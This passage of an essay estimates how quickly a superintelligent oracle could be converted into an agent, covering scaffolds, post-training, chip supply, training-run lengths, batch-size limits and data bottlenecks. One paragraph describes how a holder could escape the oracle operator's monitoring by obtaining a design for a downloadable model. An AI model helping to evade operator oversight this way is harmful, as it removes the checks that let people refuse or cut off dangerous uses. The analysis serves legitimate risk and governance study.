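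The models inside today's scaffolds are not pure oracles, which complicates all this evidence. As Bengio and his co-authors note, developers usually make language models goal-directed by training them to follow instructions and rewarding responses that people prefer. A short loop therefore succeeds partly because of earlier post-training. A Scientist AI that had only ever estimated probabilities might need a more careful scaffold or some post-training.

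### When the holder can only send questions

A holder who can question an oracle but doesn't have its weights can't post-train it unless whoever has the weights offers that as a service. The holder can still build a scaffold. Hu and colleagues stress that their method needs only paid access to a model over the internet and no specialised chips.

Working through questions alone has a cost, which *Computing with Agentic Oracles* analyses in terms of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. If an oracle keeps nothing between questions, the scaffold has to send it whatever it needs to know every time. Suppose that each step adds k tokens to the record and that the scaffold sends the full record at every step. After N steps it has sent

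k + 2k + … + Nk = kN(N + 1)/2 tokens.

If the scaffold resends the full record at every step, a task of 1,000 steps at 500 tokens each uses about 250 million tokens, though the record itself is only 500,000 tokens long. The scaffold can send summaries instead, but they may leave out something important. An oracle that kept its own notes would avoid most of this resending, but a holder who doesn't control the system can't add that feature.

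Whoever runs the oracle could also slow the loop down, refuse suspicious questions or cut the holder off. They would see thousands of questions about what to do next, so the holder could hardly hide the conversion from them. It would be safer for the holder to ask once for a complete design that runs on a different model, such as one whose weights anyone can download. The holder could also use the oracle's answers to train that model. Either way, the agent would no longer depend on the oracle, but it would probably be much less capable. The holder would also need their own chips to run it, and many more to train it.

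### Software before chips, and chips before factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, puts the delays in a similar order. It considers how long each type of improvement takes to have an effect when AI systems improve AI. Software improvements are quickest, and their main delay is training new models. Better chip technology takes longer because manufacturers have to adopt it in their factories and then make a stock of new chips. Producing more chips takes longest because it requires new factories.

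These delays are useful for comparing agent designs because, like conversion time, they mostly begin once somebody has had the idea. Scaffolds and post-training are among the fastest software changes, and Forethought expects some improvements of this type to take far less time than a new model. New models come next, and a design that needs hardware could take almost any amount of time beyond that. If the oracle only changes a chip's layout, existing factories can often start printing it without delay, but if it calls for better chip-printing machines, the holder has to wait for them.

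Physical work can also delay software. Forethought's examples are algorithms made to fit new hardware and training data that has to come from physical experiments. An oracle's design for a robot might be pure code and still be unusable until the robot has spent months collecting data.

Forethought does not expect the slow parts to limit the overall speed, partly because better AI would find ways to shorten the delays. That seems reasonable for AI progress over years, which is the question it addresses. It is less reassuring for a holder whose only design needs a new machine, since that holder has no agent until the machine works.

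### Which design a holder would try first

According to Forethought, someone trying to speed up AI would start with the improvements that take effect soonest, especially post-training and scaffolding, and move to slower ones as the gains ran out. A holder would probably do the same with agent designs. A scaffold takes few resources to try, and if it fails, the holder can go back to the oracle with a record of what went wrong.

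The most likely reason to move on is that the agent isn't reliable enough. When an oracle gives a bad answer, the user can usually ask again, but *Computing with Agentic Oracles* points out that a bad action can put the goal out of reach for good. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of such a mistake, an agent would get through 100 steps without one only about 37% of the time. Better code can catch some of these mistakes. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), where the search for a scaffold holds the model fixed, the winning scaffold kept the original instructions and added checks, one of which intercepts an empty submission and tells the agent that it hasn't changed any code. If checks like these don't help enough, the holder can post-train the model on the tasks where it fails.

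The cost of computing could also push the holder towards training. A superintelligent oracle may need so much computing for each answer that the holder can't run thousands of copies to power thousands of agents. A smaller model with the right training could do most of the work and consult the oracle only when it gets stuck. Speed matters too, since an agent that trades shares or defends a network can't wait an hour for advice.

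A holder has less reason to train a new model from scratch. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that some post-training improvements help as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would, so a holder might get a long way with an existing model. But Forethought also thinks, though it is very unsure of the figure, that AI software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. If that is roughly right, an oracle might know of a type of model so much better than current ones that a new training run would be worth the wait. A holder who lacks a good model to start from, or doesn't trust what its developers put into it, would have a reason to train a new one anyway.

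Waiting for new hardware makes sense only if nothing that runs on existing chips will do, or if the holder is planning many years ahead. The holder can also pursue more than one design at once. A scaffold can start work while a new model is training, and could even help with the training code. If the scaffold can do something useful and there are enough chips for both, choosing a slower design as well delays only the better agents that come later.

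## Whether the holder already has the computing power

The argument that an agent could be put to work in days assumes that the holder already controls the computers the design needs. Whether that is true depends on what the holder needs them for. AI developers use compute to find a design that works (mostly by trying out ideas), to train the model, and to run it. An oracle would do most of the searching, and a scaffold around an existing model needs no training, but every agent with a model inside it needs compute to run.

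### What a recipe that works first time would save

Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares three companies' R&D compute spending with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, over twelve months, they took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest of the money went to experiments, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is training material written by other models.

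MiniMax and Z.ai published their R&D compute spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took the models that each company released during a period starting one quarter after the spending period, since companies pay for a model's compute some months before it comes out. They then converted each model's training compute into money:

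cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most FLOP a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. For most training, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35%, a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP at 25% utilisation would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

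These shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the company's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's spending figure leaves out the computers it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. The shares also measure money rather than FLOP. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP.

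For a holder in a hurry, money is the more useful measure, because a chip costs about the same per hour whatever it is doing. A 9.6% share of a year's spending is therefore about 35 days' use of the whole research fleet. If OpenAI had known at the start of 2024 exactly which models to train and how, its research chips could in principle have done all of that year's final runs in five weeks. The same calculation gives 45 days for Z.ai and 82 for MiniMax. No company could put every research chip on one run, but each figure also covers several models, and a holder may need only one.

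A recipe that worked first time would save the holder between about 77% and 90% of the usual spending, and the holder would keep most of that saving even after a few failures. At OpenAI's ratio, a holder could repeat the final runs ten times before spending as much as a company without an oracle. The main exception might be the compute for synthetic data, which Denain and Wu count as part of the searching. If the recipe required a trillion words of worked examples, someone would still have to generate them.

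Denain and Wu looked for a weaker version of this saving among companies that follow the leaders. Followers can learn what works from publications, rumours and the leaders' own models, so they should waste less on experiments. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. The holder of a superintelligent oracle would have a far better source to learn from than these followers do.

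### Running copies on the machines that trained the model

The machines that trained a model are still there when training ends, and running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimated how many copies those machines could run. He adapted figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra and supposed that a human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy. Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

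Karnofsky's training figure of 10^30 FLOP is for a system built around 2036. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At 30% utilisation, all of them together would need about five years to do that much computation. By Karnofsky's method, the computing power for a training run a thousand times smaller could run about 300,000 copies for a year.

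Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more cautious version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it, and says this matches the size of the clusters (groups of connected chips) he expects by about 2027. He thinks each instance would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or slow physical events might hold it back.

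If this is right, anyone who trains an agent's model also has the compute to run many copies of it, though the compute to run many copies may not be enough to train the model.

### Models that need a lot of compute to think

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) gives the main reason to expect fewer copies. He explains that developers used to improve models mostly by using more compute in training, which they pay for once. They can also let a model think for longer about each task, but then somebody has to pay every time the model works. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach a given level, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord adds that this can equally be seen as the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. The first human-level systems might cost more to run than people cost to employ.

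The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* raises the same difficulty for Karnofsky's estimate. It considers what would happen if the first human-level AIs were as expensive to run as o3-high, the costly setting of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Ord notes that OpenAI showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

A holder who wants one agent soon, but whose model isn't good enough, could still let the model think for longer instead of waiting for a new training run. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in thinking is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in the compute for a model's initial training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that thought 10,000 times as long as usual would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. But Ord points out that many techniques for using extra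 thinking reach a plateau beyond which more makes no difference, and that extra thinking helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming.

The holder could also do the heavy computation during training, so that the agent needs less when it runs. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers started with a model that judged positions without looking ahead, and had it play 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search through possible moves and replies. They then trained the model to predict, without any search, what it had chosen with the search, and repeated the cycle many times. The same method could produce the smaller model, needing less computing power, that a holder with a slow oracle might want, but the training run would include a great deal of computation.

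Better software can offset some of the extra computing power that heavier thinking requires. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI models a given set of chips can run has more than tripled every year over the past five years. If an oracle's design contained three years' worth of such improvements, the holder could run 27 times as many copies on the same chips. An agent that did 100 times as much thinking would then need only about four times as much computing power.

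### How many agents 100,000 chips could run

Suppose the holder has 100,000 H100s, and the agent's model has a trillion weights but uses only 100 billion of them for each token, because it sends each token through a few specialised parts. Using a weight takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so each token takes about 200 billion FLOP. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips reach a lower utilisation in inference than in training, and 10% is within the range that Denain and Wu use for training that consists largely of inference. At 10% utilisation, each chip would generate about 500 tokens a second.

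That figure comes from the chip's rated speed, but it agrees fairly well with practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that its servers generated about 1,850 tokens a second per chip with a model that uses 37 billion weights per token. Scaled to a model that uses 100 billion, the rate would be about 680.

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break, then

copies = 100,000 chips × 500 tokens ÷ 50 tokens = 1,000,000.

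The true number could easily be several times lower, because the calculation leaves out the compute agents need for reading. If the agents had to think 100 times as much for each step, as in Ord's example, the cluster could run only 10,000 of them at full speed.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that the internal platform it uses most had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given moment in August 2026. By the calculation above, they would need only 3,000 H100s. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from this platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds, which is enough time to write 4,000 tokens.

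Anthropic could evidently run many more than 30,000 agents. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about a million H100s running continuously. The 30,000 agents would use 0.3% of those chips, or about 30% if each agent needed 100 times the compute assumed here. Anthropic could supply either share, since at least 66% of its compute goes to training, research and internal use. The number of agents may also depend on how much useful work the staff can find for them and how closely people have to supervise them.

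Conversion time ends when a single agent does something useful, so for the speed claim a holder needs only enough chips to run one copy. A trillion weights of one byte each take 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the holder needs at least 13 chips. Operators usually install them in servers of eight, so in practice the holder needs 16. At $2 per chip-hour, 16 chips would cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year. They could run about 160 ordinary agents, or one or two that think 100 times as much.

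### A laboratory, a state and a small group

An AI laboratory with its own cluster comes closest to already having the computing power. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, so its managers could presumably give some of it to a new agent within hours. Taking chips from customers would be expensive, because the company earned $16.3 billion in the half-year on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 for every dollar. Interrupting research would lose it much less revenue, at least at first.

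Even a leading laboratory may not own the machines it uses. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) describes Anthropic as renting its chips, buildings and power, so in principle a landlord or a government could interfere with its use of them. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Programmers usually have to adapt software to each type, and a training run generally uses only one, so the holder may not be able to use all its chips as a single machine.

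A state could in theory get hold of more chips than any single laboratory. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so most of it was available to others. The 100,000 chips in the worked example are only half a percent of the world total. But a state can requisition only chips that are on its own territory or belong to companies it can give orders to, and some states have very few of either. Even a state with plenty of data centres would need legal powers and the cooperation of the engineers who run the machines, and other customers would already be using the chips. In an emergency, a state might overcome these obstacles in days or weeks, much as the US Air Force quickly found howitzer barrels for its bunker-busting bomb in 1991. Without an emergency, the requisition could end up in court.

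A state could run agents in scattered data centres, but those centres would be much less useful for training a new model. Ord explains that training benefits greatly from having all the chips in one place, whereas developers can spread inference across many locations.

For a small group that has to rent computing power, much depends on the kind of design it gets. If the design is a scaffold, the group can query someone else's model or download one whose weights are public. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings, puts such open models about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. A small company can afford to rent the 16 chips needed to run one.

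The final training runs for MiniMax's models cost about $32 million by Denain and Wu's estimate, which a rich group could afford. OpenAI's 2024 runs cost about $480 million, or 240 million chip-hours at $2 each, and a group would have to rent 100,000 chips for 100 days to match them. Stealing a finished model would avoid the cost of training, but Ord points out that a thief who takes the weights of a model that thinks at length still has to pay for the computing power it uses to think.

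Karnofsky expected small holders to catch up by putting their first agents to work and renting more machines with the money the agents earned. 80,000 Hours illustrates how profitable this could be with a chip that costs $2 an hour to run, does the work of a human professional and brings in $20 or even $200 an hour. But small holders can grow this way only if someone has chips to rent out.

### Finding chips in a shortage

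In 2026 chips are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, and Anthropic says its customers consistently want more than it can supply. The shortage exists even though manufacturers have been doubling their output of AI chips roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours, and the leading AI companies have been increasing their compute three- to fourfold a year.

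Much of the new supply already has a buyer. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites an earlier Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not it used the capacity. Other totals differ because they count different agreements. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. A newcomer seeking 100,000 chips would be competing with buyers like Anthropic.

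Shortages affect several parts of the supply chain at once. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand, and that customers were still asking for more. New chip factories take years to build. Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, by Epoch AI's count. A data centre also needs transformers, cables and a grid connection. In June 2026, the US federal energy regulator told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK.

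Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic bought its current capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. That is probably the best guide to how long a holder without chips would wait for a large cluster through ordinary channels. A determined builder can be quicker. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it set up a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power at first. It also had the money and a supplier willing to deliver that many chips.

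A holder in xAI's position would wait about four months before training could begin, while one who had to sign an ordinary contract might wait more than a year. An oracle could shorten the wait by designing an agent that runs on whatever computing power the holder can rent that week. The agent would then have to be a smaller model or a scaffold, and it might be less capable.

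## How long the training takes

Once the holder has the chips, the length of a training run depends on how much computation the model needs and how fast the chips can do it:

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

If the design needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.4 times as much as the largest run in Epoch AI's list of training times, training would take about 84 days on 200,000 H100s, or about 4.6 years on 10,000. These estimates use the H100's peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 35%, which a well-run cluster might reach.

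If the oracle's recipe produced an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the larger cluster would finish in about 8 days and the smaller one in five and a half months. A tenfold saving would be modest for a superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold every year, so it would equal roughly two years of ordinary progress. If the recipe were a hundred times as efficient, the smaller cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in 17 days.

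The formula is fairly accurate for real runs. Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run used up to 16,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, the formula gives 79 days, and Epoch AI lists 89. xAI's Grok 3 needed 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and reportedly ran on about 100,000 H100s, according to Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. The formula gives 117 days, but the listed figure is 90. Some of the gap may come from the inputs, since outsiders usually have to estimate a company's training compute, and hardware failures during a run also change the utilisation.

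### Why developers let runs last for months

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 15 days in 2020. GPT-4 took 95 days, and most of the largest models since then have taken about three months. Across 38 language models that were among the five largest of their time, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer training accounts for less than half of the growth in compute. Grok 3 used about 1,100 times as much compute as GPT-3 but took only six times as long to train.

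Epoch AI estimates that training runs will stop getting longer once they last about 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, the largest runs would reach 8.6 months in about May 2027.

The reasoning comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. They consider a developer with a fixed budget who has to finish a model by time T and is choosing when to buy chips and start. A developer who starts early can train for longer, but one who waits can buy better chips. If the computation that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g, a run that starts at time S gets

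FLOP per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S),

where H₀ is what a dollar's worth of chips can do per year at the outset. This is largest when T − S, the length of the run, equals 1/g. Chips become about 1.35 times as cost-effective each year, which makes g about 0.30 and the best length about 3.3 years. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms raises g to about 1.40, and the best length falls to 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer who trained for much longer would lose to a rival who started later with better methods.

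This limit is short mostly because people expect better algorithms. If an oracle's recipe is already as good as any its holder will get, the only reason to wait is for better chips, and the limit goes back up to about 3.3 years.

Developers also probably don't think this way. In *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a forum post, a student with a mentor at Epoch AI checked the reasoning against 95 past runs. The average run used a chip two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Longer runs also got far more computation per dollar than shorter ones, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. People associated with EleutherAI, an open-source research group, told the student that they don't plan around future chips because they can't predict them. New chips come out only every year or two, so a developer who delays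 by a few months usually can't get a better chip.

The student concluded with more than 95% confidence that the theory does not describe how developers choose the length of training runs. The theory's limits on length fit the data better, since the longest run lasted six months, which contradicted only the tightest version of the theory. The student suggested about six months as a crude limit for runs before 2030.

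None of this sets a minimum training time. Developers run their chips for months because it lets them train a bigger model without finding more chips or more power. A holder in a hurry would instead want a good enough model as soon as possible. At a fixed rent per chip-hour, a run on 100,000 chips for 10 days costs the same as a run on 10,000 chips for 100 days. Sevilla and colleagues point out that anyone who rents chips already has a reason to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on a great many of them. By the formula, 200,000 H100s could do GPT-4's 95 days of training in three and a half days. The holder would then have to get the chips and divide the work among them.

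### Work that more chips can't speed up

A model learns in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate how changing each weight would improve its predictions, and update the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights, so the steps have to happen in order. Within a step, the text also has to pass through the model's layers in order. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) identifies these two constraints as the central obstacle to much larger training runs.

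The simplest way to use more chips is to make each batch larger and divide it among them, so that the model learns more from each step and needs fewer steps. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in 2017 cut the training of an image classifier from 29 hours on 8 chips to one hour on 256, a 29-fold speedup from 32 times as many chips.

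This stops working well beyond what researchers call the critical batch size. In a widely used approximation, training with batches of size B takes

steps = K × (1 + C/B),

where C is the critical size and K is the number of steps that would still be necessary with infinitely large batches. At the critical size, training takes 2K steps. If the holder doubles the batch from there, the number of steps falls by a quarter, to 1.5K, but the total amount of text processed rises by half. With unlimited chips, the holder could at best halve the number of steps.

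The critical batch size tends to grow as the model improves, so developers often start with small batches and enlarge them later. According to Lyu and colleagues, Meta raised the batch for Llama 3 from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, and MiniMax went from 16 million to 128 million for one of its models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with a billion weights, trained on this kind of schedule, did slightly better than the original run in 43% fewer steps. An oracle could presumably work out a near-perfect schedule in advance.

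Each step also has a minimum length. When chips share the work of a single layer, they have to exchange results after almost every calculation, and even the smallest message between chips takes time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of a 120-layer model in which each message takes 9 microseconds. With four messages per layer, a step takes at least about 4.3 milliseconds.

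Present-day training is far from this limit. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token, so Llama 3.1 405B must have processed roughly 16 trillion tokens. At 16 million tokens a step, that is about a million steps of roughly eight seconds each. For a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text, in batches of 4 million, Epoch AI's minimum comes to about six hours. The holder would run out of chips long before reaching the limit on steps, because doing the computation in six hours at 35% utilisation would take about 16 million H100s, or four-fifths of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates exists in the world.

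Efficiency would fall before that point, because chips spend more of their time moving data as more of them share a run. Epoch AI estimates that with 2024 methods and hardware, the largest run that could be done efficiently in three months was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 40 times the size of the example above, so the loss should be small for a run of 84 days on 200,000 chips. It might be considerable if the same run were done in a week on 2.4 million chips.

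Choosing how to divide the work is difficult, and a good choice saves time. Lyu and colleagues tuned the training of a 34-billion-weight model on 128 chips. The model reached its target in 128 hours when they aimed for the most text per second, 158 hours when they aimed to learn the most from each token, and 88 hours when they balanced the two. A recipe that included the best settings could therefore save about a third of the time compared with the obvious approach of maximizing text per second, though the best settings depend on which chips the holder has.

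A shortage of text could make the limit on steps much more serious. Developers who run out of new text have to train on the same text repeatedly, and Min found that small models then learn best from unusually small batches, which means many more steps. Min extrapolated this to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. The best run would go through the text about 214 times in 340 million steps, and at 2.1 seconds a step it would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Eight times as many chips would make it only 3.75 times as fast.

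Min calls this example illustrative, and it goes far beyond the models in the experiments, which had at most 1.5 billion weights. Nobody would really wait 22 years, and Min's experiments suggest that someone with a short deadline should use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model. A holder with plenty of chips but little text would still have to give up some quality to finish quickly.

### Learning from tasks that take hours

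Agents learn much of their behaviour through trial and reward. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The model has to finish an attempt before it can be graded, so long tasks slow training even when chips are plentiful. If training takes 200 updates in sequence and each attempt takes eight hours, the run lasts at least 67 days. Developers can shorten this by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

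Training on long tasks also yields little information for the computation it uses. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, the attempt provides at most one bit, however long it is. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. METR, which tests AI systems, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task in one test suite, and o3 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The model probably read most of those tokens rather than writing them, but even if it wrote only a tenth, one attempt would take nearly nine hours at 50 tokens a second.

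Larger batches help here too, up to a point. Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems and varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 4,096, with eight attempts at each. Up to 1,024 problems, the model learned about as much from each attempt as it did with small batches, so doubling the batch roughly halved the number of updates. At 2,048 and above, it learned less from each attempt. On a fixed set of chips, the best settings reached the target up to 29% sooner. But when they doubled the batch without adjusting the size of each weight update, the model needed 67% more attempts, which slowed training overall.

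If longer tasks make training slower, AI progress should have slowed as developers moved to them, but it has not visibly done so. Goedecke suggests two reasons in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* Training code is full of mistakes that waste enormous amounts of computation, so fixing them may save more computation than longer tasks add. Some of the recent gains may also come from traits such as persistence, which developers might be able to instil with little computation. These explanations are speculative, but they could also apply to an agent designed by an oracle. A superintelligence that wrote the training code would presumably make few such mistakes, and it might find ways to teach long tasks through short ones.

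The oracle could also break long tasks into parts that a computer can grade separately, which would provide more feedback per hour. This is harder when the result depends on the outside world. For example, an agent learning to negotiate contracts can't get quick feedback on whether the customer will still be happy a year later.

### Post-training in about a day

Post-training an existing model takes far less time than training a new one, at least for small models. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), researchers used trial and reward to teach models with 4 and 9 billion weights to manage their own notes on long tasks. Each run made 200 updates on six chips and took 19.6 to 23.6 hours. The average score varied only modestly across five repeats of the main method's training, with a mean of 55.3 and a standard deviation of 2.9, so a holder with a sound recipe might need only one run.

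Other recent runs took between half a day and three days. *E³-Orch* (2026) reports 36.2 hours to train a system that coordinates several agents. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models with 7 or 8 billion weights took 60 to 72 hours on one machine with four H200s, a successor to the H100. The runs in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) took about 12 to 24 hours, and the shortest used worked examples rather than trial and reward. All the experiments in that project took 2,000 to 2,500 chip-hours, and a developer with a recipe that worked the first time could skip most of the equivalent experiments.

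AI agents can already do some of this work unaided. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent up to 10 hours to post-train a model, and many agents stopped early. Nearly all the agents relied on worked examples to train their models, often rewriting the training program several times. Only agents based on Claude models also tried training by trial and reward, as a second stage.

A serious holder of the superintelligence would probably want to post-train a much larger model. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 12 times as much computation for each token as one that uses 8 billion. The largest run in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* took 288 chip-hours, so the same run on the larger model would take about 3,600 chip-hours, or a day and a half on 100 chips. Harder tasks would lengthen the training because each attempt uses more tokens, and a task that takes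 hours would still take hours on any number of chips.

The claim that an agent could be running in days looks reasonable if the design calls for post-training an existing model and the practice material exists. Training a new model in that time requires a very large cluster, a very efficient recipe, or both.

### Retraining again and again

In some forecasts, retraining is a much bigger delay. These forecasts concern how quickly AI could improve once it does all AI research itself, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note by Tom Davidson from March 2025, compares this scenario with and without retraining.

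Davidson's model starts just after someone has trained an AI that can do all AI research, using 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. Software improves about ten times as fast as it did when he was writing. In the version without retraining, every improvement takes effect immediately, and all the compute used to train the AI goes into finding better algorithms. In the version with retraining, half of that compute is used to find better algorithms and the other half to continually retrain the AI, so new methods affect the AI's abilities only as training with them accumulates. As training makes the AI more productive, it finds better methods faster.

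In Davidson's model, this feedback eventually makes software quality infinite. He says real progress would reach some other limit first, but the time the model takes to get there is a convenient measure of speed. With his main settings, it takes about 5 months without retraining and about 16 with it. If the initial run lasts 30 days instead of 100, the version with retraining takes about 10 months, so retraining roughly doubles the time rather than tripling it.

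The delay is smaller still if developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Davidson's best guess is that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If each cycle includes retraining, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation. The pace then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, a delay of only about 20%. This assumes that they can spread the work over enough chips to finish in half the time, and Davidson notes that retraining could be a much bigger obstacle if they can't.

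Davidson models many generations of improvement. The 11 extra months in his main case come from repeatedly waiting for better training while the AI does its own research. Someone who already has a superintelligent oracle is past that stage and needs only one training run, of perhaps 30 or 100 days, to convert it into an agent. Davidson's extra months are therefore a poor guide to conversion time, unless the first agent is too weak to be useful and the holder needs a series of better ones.

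His last step does apply to a single conversion. Any gain in efficiency can be used to get a better model or a shorter run, and a holder in a hurry can use all of it to shorten the run.

### Recordings that nobody has made

The training formula leaves out the time it takes to get training material. An agent can easily practise programming, because a computer can run the code and check the result. But few people have recorded, step by step, how they run a warehouse or handle a difficult client. If an agent has to learn from such recordings, somebody has to make them before the training can finish.

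Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow AI down without stopping it. Today's models need vast numbers of examples, but Forethought assumes that AI researchers far better than people would find a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same training method can also teach Go. So Forethought expects that a method developed entirely on digital tasks would also work for real jobs, even ones the AI had never seen.

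An AI that learned this way would still need some real examples. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience. If only one person does a job, the AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice. Companies might refuse to share their recordings because rivals could end up with the skills, but Forethought thinks giving each company exclusive use of the AI trained on its recordings would often solve this. It guesses that AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of the software explosion.

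Forethought concedes two further slowdowns. Once AI surpasses the best human experts, it can't improve its training material by copying them and has to invent better examples itself. And when it invents a new technique, there are no textbooks or shared code for the next model to learn it from. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

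Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes the opposing view in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that better learning methods can't make up for missing data. Much of what experts know is unwritten, and some of the data would have to come from studies that nobody has done. Reed suspects that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and explained their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to train on it would fail. He expects many such delays to add up to several years.

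Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI developers, reports a shortage of experts who can design them. He warns that anyone who rushes the work will "just produce slop". He may be right about the current business, but he also has a commercial interest in expertise being scarce. Other sceptics argue that a model can't write realistic examples of messy real situations until it understands them, and can't understand them until it has such examples.

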